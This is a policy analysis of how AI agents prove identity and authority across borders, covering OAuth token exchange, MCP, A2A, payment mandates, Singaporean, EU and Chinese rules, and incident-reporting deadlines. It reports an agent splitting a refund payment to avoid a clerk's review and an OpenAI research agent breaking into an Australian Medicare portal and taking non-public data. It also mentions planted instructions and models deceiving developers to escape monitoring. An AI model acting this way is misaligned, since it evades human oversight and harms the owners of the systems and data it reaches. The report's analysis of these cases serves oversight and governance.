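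The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a response to a NIST consultation, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of safe behaviour, and that agents should need safety certification to act in sensitive contexts. A token could easily include a certificate number, but someone would still have to test the agent, and the retailer would have to decide whether to trust a foreign tester.

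Identity can at least limit the damage from a planted instruction. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, includes a question about how to minimise the impact of such an instruction after it has worked. An agent with permission to place one order of up to €250 with a retailer can't spend €5,000 there, whatever it has read.

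### One purchase, step by step

The shopper logs in to the US company's service and approves the purchase of one coat from the retailer in Lyon for no more than €250. The company's authorisation server, the software that grants permissions, then issues a token, a short signed digital record of the approval. The agent also has its own credential.

To get a token that the retailer can use, the agent now sends the server the shopper's token and its own credential, and names the retailer. This procedure comes from OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020. OAuth is a common way for people to let one service act for them at another without giving it their password. The server checks that the shopper's approval covers the request and then issues a token like this one.

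| Field | In this purchase | What it means for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The US company's authorisation server | Who vouches for everything else in the token |
| Subject | A code that stands for the shopper | On whose behalf the order is |
| Acting agent | The shopping agent | Who is placing the order |
| Audience | The retailer's order system | The token is for this retailer and no other |
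| Scope | Place one order, up to €250 | What the agent may do |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | When to stop accepting the token |

An OAuth scope is only a label, such as "place order", so a price limit requires an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry details such as amounts.

The company signs the token with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The retailer's software looks up the issuer in its list of trusted issuers. It then gets the public key from the address it has on file for that issuer, because a forger could put any address in the token. It uses the key to check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed €250 to €2,500 since the company signed the token.

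The retailer still has to check that the token's audience is its own order system, that the ten minutes aren't over and that the price is within the limit. A €260 coat fails the last check even though the signature is valid. If all three checks pass, the retailer accepts the order and keeps a record of the token.

Someone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on responses to the concept paper, recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. It also mentions a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession as a defence against many thefts. Under this standard, the agent signs each request with a key linked to the token, so a thief would need that key too.

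The retailer may prefer to issue the final token itself after checking a signed statement from the US company. This lets the retailer apply its own rules on what agents may do, but it still has to decide whether to trust the company's statement.

According to NIST, it has quickly become common for people to skip all of these steps and give the agent their password. The retailer then sees only the shopper's account and may not realise that an agent is using it. The token exchange standard calls a similar arrangement impersonation and distinguishes it from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. The standard allows both, so a retailer that wants to know when it is dealing with an agent must require a token that names the agent.

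### When the agent hands work to a second agent

Suppose the shopping agent leaves the delivery arrangements to a second agent, run by a courier in Germany. If the shopping agent forwarded its own token, the retailer would believe it was still dealing with the shopping agent. The courier's agent would also have permission to place an order, which it doesn't need.

A second token exchange avoids both problems. The US company's server receives the current token and the courier agent's credential, and issues a new token. The shopper is still the subject, but the actor field now identifies the courier's agent, with the shopping agent nested inside it as the previous actor. The token's scope is limited to choosing a delivery time for this order, and it expires after five minutes. The US company must have some reason to trust the courier's credential, so each new organisation in the chain requires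 another decision about trust.

The list of previous agents is of limited use to the retailer. Under the standard, the retailer must base its decision on the main fields and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. This keeps decisions simple, but a retailer that distrusts an earlier agent can't use the list to reject the request. The earlier agents also don't sign their entries, so the retailer has to trust the issuer to write the whole list accurately.

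The standard also lets the issuer decide whether a new token carries less authority than the old one. NIST mentions a draft specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to carry the context along a chain of people and agents and reduce the authority at each handover. Even then, the smaller permissions can together exceed the original limit. If the shopping agent has €250 to spend and gives three other agents €100 each, every token is within the limit, but together they allow €300. If the agents buy from three different retailers, no retailer can see that the total is too high. Singapore's refund agent avoided a clerk in much the same way, by splitting a payment. As in that case, somebody has to keep a running total.

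Cancelling is also difficult. If the shopper changes their mind after three minutes, a retailer that only checks signatures might accept the original token for another seven. The retailer could check every token with the issuer, but this slows down the purchase and lets the US company see each time the shopper uses the agent at a shop.

### What MCP, Agent2Agent and payment mandates carry

OAuth deals with permission, so agents need other protocols to exchange work. The best-known of these connect agents to tools, to each other and to payment systems.

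| Protocol | What it connects | What it carries | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | An agent and a tool or data source | Descriptions of the tools, the agent's requests and the results | The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, since December 2025; Anthropic created it |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Two agents | A card describing an agent, then messages, tasks and results | The Linux Foundation since June 2025; Google created it |
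| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | An agent, merchants and payment companies | Signed mandates recording what the user authorised | Google launched it in September 2025 with payment and technology companies |

The shopping agent might use MCP to search the retailer's catalogue and place the order. Booth and colleagues note that MCP relies on existing identity standards, with OAuth as the main method of authorisation. Its rules forbid a tool from accepting a token issued for another service. MCP also lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task, such as a coat size. NIST warns that a tool could use this feature to obtain a password, although MCP's guidelines discourage using it for sensitive information.

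If the coat arrived with a torn sleeve, the shopping agent could use A2A to contact the retailer's refund agent. It would find the refund agent's card, which lists the agent's skills, address and accepted login methods. It would then send the complaint and a photo, and receive updates, such as a notice that a clerk has yet to approve the refund. The refund agent's operator writes the card, so a valid signature on it shows who published it but doesn't show that the agent handles refunds well.

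Mandates for payments are more specific than either. Google's AP2 launched with three kinds. In a cart mandate, the user signs for an exact basket at an exact price. An intent mandate records instructions in advance, such as a warm coat under €250, so that the agent can buy when the user isn't present. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

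An OAuth token contains the US company's statement that the shopper gave permission. A mandate can contain the shopper's own signature, which is stronger evidence if the shopper later disputes the charge. A bank could easily use it to show that the shopper agreed to spend up to €250 on a coat, but it would be harder to show that a thin raincoat met the instruction to buy a warm one.

Agentic commerce has several rival protocols. IMDA's framework lists OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, Alipay's Agentic Mobile Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. The retailer in Lyon might have to support more than one to serve customers in the United States and China. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, argues for open standards in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He points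 out that the American payment industry moved to chip cards only after its annual fraud losses passed $16 billion, and he wants companies to agree on standards for agents sooner. He lists Google's payments protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework as contributions.

### The gaps that Singapore identifies

In its agentic framework, IMDA finds three weaknesses in current identity systems. Permissions are typically fixed in advance, logins are built around one individual, and neither works well for agents that create other agents.

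Fixed permissions are a problem because an agent's needs change during a task. The refund agent might need to see only a customer's last order for most complaints, but two years of orders when it suspects fraud. Always giving it two years of orders exposes far more than it usually needs, while never doing so means it misses some fraud. IMDA would like permissions to change with the context, the level of risk and the task, so other software must decide, while the agent is working, whether its suspicion is strong enough to justify the wider access.

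Logins designed for one person cause problems when an agent works for several people. Suppose a clerk may approve refunds of up to $500 and a manager up to $5,000, and both instruct the same agent in one conversation. The company's system has to identify whose authority the agent is using for each refund. If it records only that the refund agent logged in at nine o'clock, an auditor can't tell whether the manager approved a $3,000 refund.

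Chains of sub-agents make this worse. The refund agent might start one agent to read photos, another to check the delivery and a third to write to the customer, and each of these could start more. These sub-agents may exist for only a few seconds. Registering each by hand would be impractical, but if they all shared the first agent's identity, the logs would be almost useless for finding which one made a mistake.

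IMDA describes the field as evolving and, for now, advises organisations to give each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also advises them to record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user, and to keep all their agents' identities and permissions in one central system so they can find and remove agents that are no longer needed.

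The advice is to give each agent only the authority it needs, for a limited time or session, and a clear way to ask for more. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. The clerk could therefore let the agent pay $500 but not $3,000. The company should also record each delegation.

IMDA adds that authorisations should generally be non-transferable. Handing work to a courier's agent is consistent with this advice if that agent gets a new, narrower token instead of the first agent's own. The option of linking an agent to a supervising agent needs more care, because if the supervisor is itself linked only to another agent, the company could have a complete record that doesn't lead to a person.

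A company can already follow much of this advice internally. IMDA cites Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud as providers extending companies' identity systems to agents. The Singapore company could register the refund agent in one of these systems, but a retailer in Lyon would have no automatic reason to trust the entry.

### NIST's initiative and the spring consultations

NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. CAISI, the American institute in the joint testing network, leads it. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols; and research on agent security and identity. The initiative's main page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, mentions technical meetings and gap analyses of existing standards.

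The initiative aims at both smooth connections between agents everywhere and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These goals are compatible if other countries are willing to use protocols designed by American companies, as they often have been with internet standards, but harder to reconcile if a government thinks identity should be under national control.

The identity concept paper came out on 5 February, shortly before the initiative, and was open for comment until 2 April. It proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) that would use commercial products to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth and colleagues asked, for example, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to link its actions to a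 person's approval.

In one response, SpruceID (2026), a company that sells identity software, recommended giving every working agent a unique identifier and tying its identity to its capabilities, so that the environment in which it runs enforces both. Kotz's summary of comments from two industry coalitions put more weight on what happens after a failure. The coalitions want logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did, so that organisations can reconstruct events and assign responsibility.

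The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for 10 November. The project was still only planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI") reports that the centre has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The centre has replaced fixed consultation periods with continuous feedback, and a draft project description is still to come.

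Even when the project starts, it won't cover the purchase in Lyon. Booth and colleagues limit the first effort to agents that companies use internally, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a reasonable start, because a company controls both its own agents and the systems they use. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, since a business has little or no control over their identity. People will also keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

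### Other bodies setting rules for agent identity

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) announced a focus group on trustworthy agents at its summit in Geneva on 9 July 2026. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group will develop frameworks for recognising agents, keeping them within limits and holding them answerable to the people they act for. The ITU uses focus groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists, so companies have no rules to apply yet. But governments belong to the ITU, so it is a more natural place than an industry association to discuss whose identity records countries should accept.

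Industry associations are closer to having something companies can use. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on OAuth. In October 2025 it published a paper on identity for agents, which IMDA recommends for a fuller account of the gaps. The foundation also has a standard way for an application to get a decision from a separate system on whether to allow an action. The retailer in Lyon could use this standard to apply one set of rules to all the agents that visit its site.

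The FIDO Alliance is known for passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or a device code instead of a password. It is now looking at how to issue agents with authenticators linked to a user's identity, though NIST describes this work as in its early phases. Shikiar wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, a defined scope and a person who can withdraw its authority at any time. His requirements, like IMDA's identity advice, cover who authorised an action but not whether it was sensible.

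Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen proposals at the IETF to use the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, to find and identify agents. One from Verisign would add two kinds of DNS entry, one with an agent's connection details and the other listing where to find such entries. Another, from the domain company Identity Digital, would link an agent to a responsible organisation and keep the link traceable after a change of keys or domain owner.

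A third proposal, Groundmark, has no central registry. The agent signs its request, its public key is in the DNS, and a separate service confirms who operates the agent and must disclose how it checked. That disclosure could matter across borders, because a foreign authority can't judge a confirmation without knowing whether the service examined company records or only sent an email.

The IETF held a special session on the subject in Vienna in July but had not yet formed a working group when Domain Brief reported on it. The companies behind these proposals also have a commercial interest in the outcome. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It* makes this point in its title. DNS is still a reasonable choice, since nearly every retailer already uses it. But controlling a domain name proves nothing else about the holder, and a fraudster can register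 one in minutes.

The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project that began in China, uses decentralised identifiers. An operator publishes an agent's public keys at an address the operator controls, and others can then check the agent's signature without consulting a central registry. This approach is similar in purpose to some of the DNS proposals, but the protocol's message formats differ from those of A2A.

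Software can translate between protocols, but signed messages are harder to translate because any change to the signed text makes the signature invalid. A gateway between a Chinese agent and the retailer in Lyon could send the original message along with the translation, but the retailer would need to be able to read the original. Otherwise, the gateway would have to sign the translation itself, and the retailer would have to trust the gateway.

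### The debate in Singapore's Parliament

Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's Parliament, proposed a national digital identity system for agents on 4 November 2026. According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), she argued that agents act on people's behalf, so it no longer makes sense to treat them as machines that people operate. She said agents need to be identifiable and accountable, and suggested a registry where anyone dealing with an agent could verify its identity and mandate.

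Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied for the government. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), she supported the proposal's aims and agreed that agents should be able to work across platforms without "walled gardens". She said confidence in agents depends on being able to establish an agent's identity, the limits of its authority and who answers for its actions. She did not commit to a registry, but the government will build on emerging standards with industry and assess whether it eventually needs one.

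Several smaller projects are under way in Singapore. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with banks and AI companies on a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keeps a record for auditors. IMDA is exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether DNS can identify agents across platforms. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them.

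Tin's registry would give retailers one place to look up agents, and a government could require evidence of who runs an agent before listing it, which would be much better than a self-written card. But an early national registry might commit Singapore to a design that other countries don't adopt, and a foreign retailer would still have to decide whether to trust the registry. It would also be hard to keep the mandates current. A registry could reasonably record that the US company runs the shopping agent, but one shopper's permission for it to spend €250 in the next ten minutes belongs in a token.

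GovTech's registry should be easier to run because the government employs the officers and controls the agents. Lau ended by saying, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Naming a responsible officer is a straightforward way to follow this principle within one government, but naming the responsible person is much harder when a purchase involves a shopper, a US company and a German courier.

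### Valid signatures from unrecognised issuers

The retailer's software in Lyon reports that the token's signature is valid, which means that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this text. A fraudster could invent a company, create a key, register a domain and produce equally valid signatures within a day. The retailer therefore relies on its list of trusted issuers, and the protocol doesn't determine who belongs on that list.

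For an ordinary purchase, private arrangements may be enough. The retailer mostly wants to be paid, so if a card network guarantees payments from approved agents, the retailer has little reason to worry about the legal status of the US company's identity checks. Similarly, browser makers decide which issuers of website certificates to trust, and people in nearly every country rely on those decisions without a treaty.

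Official recognition matters more when the law requires someone to verify a person's identity or age. If the shopper were buying wine instead of a coat, the retailer would have to make sure it wasn't selling alcohol to a child. If the agent were opening a bank account, the bank would have to identify the customer by methods its regulator accepts. A token stating that the US company has checked the shopper's age or passport might be accurate, but a French authority has no duty to accept it.

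Countries already have some arrangements for recognising each other's electronic identities and signatures.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Why it doesn't settle the shopping agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on electronic identity (eIDAS) | Public bodies accept electronic IDs that other member states have notified, if the level of assurance is high enough | Singapore is outside the system, and the IDs are for people and organisations |
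| EU rules on qualified signatures | A qualified electronic signature has the legal effect of a handwritten one in every member state | Equal treatment for a provider outside the EU requires recognition by the EU |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020 | The parties endeavour to make their digital identity systems interoperable | No party has to accept another's IDs, and neither the EU nor the US belongs |
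| UN model law on identity management and trust services (2022) | Foreign identity services have the same legal effect as domestic ones if they are comparably reliable | It applies only where a country has enacted it |

The EU arrangement for electronic IDs is the most demanding. A French tax office that requires an electronic ID for an online service has to accept an Estonian one that meets the conditions, even though Estonia designed it differently. This works because EU law defines levels of assurance and lets other member states examine a scheme before they have to accept it. The US has its own levels in NIST's digital identity guidelines, which Booth and colleagues plan to apply to agents. A crosswalk could pair the American levels with the European ones, but it would have the same limits as the others.

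An EU court can't reject an electronic signature as evidence merely because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified standard. So the retailer could still use the US company's token as evidence in a dispute. But the token wouldn't have the stronger legal effect of a qualified signature, and the retailer might have to call experts to explain why the token is reliable.

Recognising the shopper's ID wouldn't establish the agent's authority either. Suppose France agreed to accept Singpass, Singapore's national digital ID. The retailer would then know who the shopper was but would still rely on the US company to confirm that the shopper had allowed the agent to buy a coat. A mandate that the shopper signed with a recognised ID would close this gap, at least for purchases where the shopper approves the exact basket.

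The law also has to determine who is bound by what the agent does. A UN model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, and otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. In the coat example, that person could be the shopper who gave the instruction, although there is some case for the US company that operates the agent. A token that names both is useful evidence, but a court still has to choose between them.

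A practical agreement between two countries could be narrow. They might accept each other's official records of which company runs an agent, and agree on how to suspend an operator that issues false tokens. A retailer would then know whom to contact or sue if something went wrong. Each country would keep its own rules on what agents may buy, as importing countries keep their own rules for routers, and neither would have to accept the other's standards for how agents should behave.

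### The privacy objection

An identity that makes an agent accountable can also make its user easier to track. If the shopping agent presents the same identifier for the shopper to retailers in Lyon, Osaka and Toronto, those retailers could combine their records and learn what the shopper buys and reads, and perhaps what illnesses they have. The US company may be able to see even more, especially if each retailer contacts it to check a token. A national registry that logged every check could give a government much the same information.

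Some critics object to the distribution of power as well as to the data. In *Re*, a short post on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Adrian (2026) argues that OAuth designs favour institutions over individuals. In the coat purchase, for instance, the US company decides which tokens to issue and can stop the agent from working, while the shopper depends on the company's records. In June 2025, civil liberties groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed a statement against digital IDs that contact the issuer whenever someone uses them. The statement was about people's IDs, but agents' tokens can also contact their issuer each time they are used.

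Supporters of identity protocols have good technical replies to privacy objections. OpenID Connect allows a shopper to have a different code at each retailer, so retailers can't use the code to match their records. With selective disclosure, a shopper can prove that they are over 18 without revealing a name or date of birth. A retailer can check a signature with a public key it has already downloaded, without telling the issuer about the purchase. A registry can list companies and their agents without listing users.

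These measures protect the shopper's privacy better for some purchases than for others. A digital newspaper subscription may need no name or address, but the retailer in Lyon needs the shopper's address to deliver the coat, whatever code the token contains. Retailers also want to recognise a customer who returns ten coats a month. Checking signatures without contacting the issuer protects privacy but makes it harder to cancel a token quickly, which is one reason to make tokens expire within minutes.

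The logs are harder to reconcile with privacy. IMDA wants organisations to record agents' actions and delegations, and according to Kotz, the coalitions want enough detail to reconstruct a failed transaction. As a compromise, the retailer could store only its own code for the shopper, while the US company keeps the link to the shopper's name and discloses it when the law requires. This would prevent routine tracking and still let investigators trace a fraud. But the retailer is in France, the shopper is in Singapore and the name is on a server in the United States, so the three countries would need to agree on whose court can order the company to reveal it.

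## What one agent's provider can reuse from country to country

The Singapore company's file on its refund agent now contains a risk assessment, a laboratory's report on 300 test complaints, records of clerks approving payments, logs of what the agent did, and a procedure for reporting incidents. The company wants to sell the agent in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China. It can reuse most of the file in the first five, mainly because their governments ask for little of it rather than because they have agreed to accept it. China asks for more, and the company needs to write a new incident report for each authority.

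### Five kinds of evidence in six markets

Retail refunds fall outside the strictest AI rules in most of these places. The agent probably isn't high-risk in the EU, and many of the duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, apply only to "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and health care. Most of the binding requirements therefore come from laws on personal data and cybersecurity, which apply because the agent reads customers' accounts.

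The table covers an agent that pays refunds of up to $200 on its own. "Significant" decisions are those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

| Market | Risk assessment | Test report | Proof of human oversight | Activity logs | Incident report | Evidence from Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Required for some leaks of personal data | Accepted in practice, if the buyer is satisfied |
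| EU | Required if the use of data is likely to be high-risk | Absent, apart from security tests | Required for significant decisions by software alone | Absent | Required for most leaks of personal data | Accepted in practice |
| United Kingdom | As in the EU | Advised | Required for significant decisions by software alone | Advised | As in the EU | Accepted in practice |
| Japan | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Required for serious leaks of personal data | Accepted in practice |
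| South Korea | Advised | Advised | Required if a customer objects to a significant decision by software alone | Required for access to personal data | Required for larger or more sensitive leaks | Accepted in practice |
| China | Required | Required for many services open to the public | Required if a customer objects to a significant decision by software alone | Required | Required for leaks and serious cyber incidents | Tests must be redone; the company can adapt the risk assessment |

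None of these markets appears to have a law that recognizes a Singaporean test report or assessment for such an agent. "Accepted in practice" means only that the company may write its own documents in any country, and a regulator that later investigates can still find them inadequate.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires an assessment when a company's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must explain why the data is necessary, what could happen to the people concerned and how the company will protect them. The Singapore company could reuse its description of the agent and its safeguards, but it might have to add a section on customers' rights if its original assessment mostly covered fraud losses. The UK has kept a similar duty in its own version of the GDPR.

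Britain has no general AI law, but in January 2025 its government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI. The code recommends assessing threats, testing systems, keeping people responsible for them and logging what the systems do. ETSI, a European standards body, then based a technical specification on the code, so a company that follows the British code has done work that buyers elsewhere may recognise.

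Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no penalties for companies. The AI Guidelines for Business give more detailed advice, including keeping logs to a reasonable extent so that others can check what a system did. A retailer in Osaka is free to accept the agent provider's existing records. It might want them in Japanese, which would mean paying for a translation but not running new tests.

South Korea has a stricter rule on logs. If a system holds personal data, the country's data protection standards require companies to keep its access records for at least one year, and for two years in some cases, such as when the system holds data on 50,000 people or more. If the Singapore company deletes its logs after six months, it can't meet this requirement later by rewriting a document.

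The company can reuse the least in China. The leading American developers haven't offered their models there, so the company would probably have to rebuild the agent on a Chinese model, and its report on 300 complaints would then describe a different agent. China also requires a security assessment for generative AI services that can influence public opinion, and authorities have applied this requirement to many public chatbots. Under the national standard GB/T 45654, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger set covering topics such as political content and discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. An agent could pass this test and still split a $380 refund to avoid a clerk's review. A company that builds on a model that has already passed may have to show less.

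Other Chinese requirements are more familiar. The law on personal information requires companies to assess the impact of any automated decision-making that uses such information and to keep the assessment for at least three years. Companies must also keep network logs for at least six months. China issued its first national guidelines for agents on 8 May 2026 and an initiative on trust and interoperability among agents on 17 July. Forkast, a technology news site, calls the initiative "less a regulatory decree" than an attempt to define how agents communicate across borders. The initiative may help a Chinese shopping agent send a complaint to the refund agent, but it wouldn't make a Chinese regulator accept a test report from Singapore.

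Changing what the agent does can matter more than changing where the company sells it. If the company turned the agent into one that ranks job applicants, the EU would, from December 2027, require evidence on risk, testing, oversight and logs. The company would also have to report serious incidents there. South Korea would require a risk management plan, human supervision and documents that show both. The refund agent's file would be a poor starting point for meeting either set of requirements, because its tests and risk assessment are about payments.

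### Same controls, different proof of human oversight

Governments largely agree on what a careful company should build. In a September speech, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, said he wanted developers to limit the tools a model can reach, build in monitoring and logging, and make sure operators can intervene (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Singapore's agentic framework recommends much the same, and the EU requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. Data protection laws in Europe and China also limit companies to the personal data they need, which in practice means giving an agent only the access it needs.

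The Singapore company can therefore build one set of controls for all six markets. For example, one log could serve several regulators if it includes everything any of them wants to see. The company would still have to decide how long to keep it, because South Korea sets a minimum period while European law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

Human oversight is harder to reuse. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 complaints in a month. It pays 7,000 small claims, sends 1,000 claims above $200 to a clerk with a recommendation to pay, and refuses the other 2,000 by itself. The company records all 1,000 reviews, including how long each took and how often the clerk disagreed. These records are good evidence under Singapore's guidance, because the company treats large payments as the high-stakes action that needs approval.

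If a customer in Lyon claims €900 for a broken sofa and the agent refuses, the relevant decision under European data protection law is the refusal, because the law covers what software decides about her. If the refusal is significant enough, she has the right to have a person review her case, to give her view and to contest the result. A €900 claim might well qualify, while a €15 claim probably wouldn't. The 1,000 records that give the company complete evidence of human oversight for Singapore don't help here, because no clerk saw any of the 2,000 refusals.

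The company could fix this by letting a clerk overturn refusals and recording what the clerk decides. Having the clerk click "confirm" on each refusal may not be enough, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. British law now gives companies more freedom to automate significant decisions, but they must still let people contest them and get a human to intervene. A crosswalk would probably pair the Singaporean and European provisions under "human oversight", and the company would find out about the missing refusals only when a customer complained.

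### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Incident reporting is a hard test of whether separate frameworks work together, because a regulator can wait a month for a risk assessment but may need to know about a serious incident the same day. New York and California have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, so incident reports should be easy to share between the two states.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Their deadlines differ from each other and from the EU's.

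| Rule | What starts the clock | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours, for the same risk |
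| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

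None of these rules covers the refund agent, which is neither a frontier model nor high-risk. If it sent one customer's records to another customer, data protection law would apply instead. The EU, the UK and South Korea each set a 72-hour deadline for reportable leaks, and Japan's regulator expects a first report within about three to five days. China requires a report within four hours for some serious cyber incidents. A company that works to the shortest deadline will meet the others, but it still has to send separate reports, and countries may differ on whether an incident must be reported at all.

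For frontier models too, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident generally involves a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a government website and hurt nobody would usually fall outside the definition.

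*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the New York law as "another unique state standard" because of differences such as the 72-hour deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit.

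Under both laws, the state's office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's. The text published by the New York State Senate still requires the developer to send New York a copy of each report at the same time. Countries could copy this arrangement, which gets the information to both authorities without making developers prepare two different reports. But neither state can designate an EU rule this way, or even the other state's.

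The laws also don't guarantee that a foreign government will hear about an incident. California's attorney general and emergency office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York's office may, but doesn't have to, send them to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

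In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

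OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing patient records or personal information. Services Australia checked this inbox once a day and read the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

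Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). According to the blog Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner (*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

The American laws would probably not have helped. The breach apparently hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't seem to meet California's definition, and New York's law wasn't yet in force. If both laws had covered the breach, and if OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it to New York by 15 August and to California by 27 August. It emailed Australia 26 days after the first deadline and 14 days after the second. But the reports would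 have gone to state offices that had no duty to notify the Australian government.

A short deadline also has no effect until the company notices the problem. In this case, 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before 12 August. OpenAI could have shortened that period by monitoring its agents better, which is one reason for regulators to ask about logs before anything goes wrong as well as afterwards.

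The Australian side had problems too. The government had no dedicated contact point that OpenAI used, and the warning went through an inbox that staff checked daily. Australia's institute belongs to the same international testing network as the American one, but the network exists to compare evaluation methods, and there is no sign that anyone used it to pass on the warning. Two governments could agree on a contact available at night and on which incidents to report without first agreeing on any other rule for agents.

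### Common tools, binding rules or national variety

People who want frameworks to work together disagree about how much of the law has to be the same. Tan thinks countries can regulate AI differently but need common ground on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should apply and how to report incidents. Tanner, Kerry, Renda and colleagues take a similar view in Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, an account of a discussion among experts. They distinguish interoperability, which suits technical systems that exchange information, from compatibility, which lets different laws coexist. People who confuse the two may present a disputed policy choice as a technical necessity.

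This distinction applies to the refund agent, since two countries can use one log format without agreeing on which refusals a customer may contest. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, introduced the tools under discussion, which include a map of AI governance and a scheme that treats a few widely used documents, such as the OECD's AI principles, as anchors for the rest. Some participants warned that too many anchors would make the scheme useless.

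The same account is more optimistic about mapping. It suggests that mapping a national framework to NIST's framework, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001 would show companies that complying with one "largely satisfies the others". The published crosswalks don't support this, since many of the requirements they link only partly overlap. Participants also thought that countries differ mostly in language and infrastructure, not in their goals. That may be true of broad principles, but in the sofa customer's case, Singapore's guidance and European law still protect different people from different mistakes.

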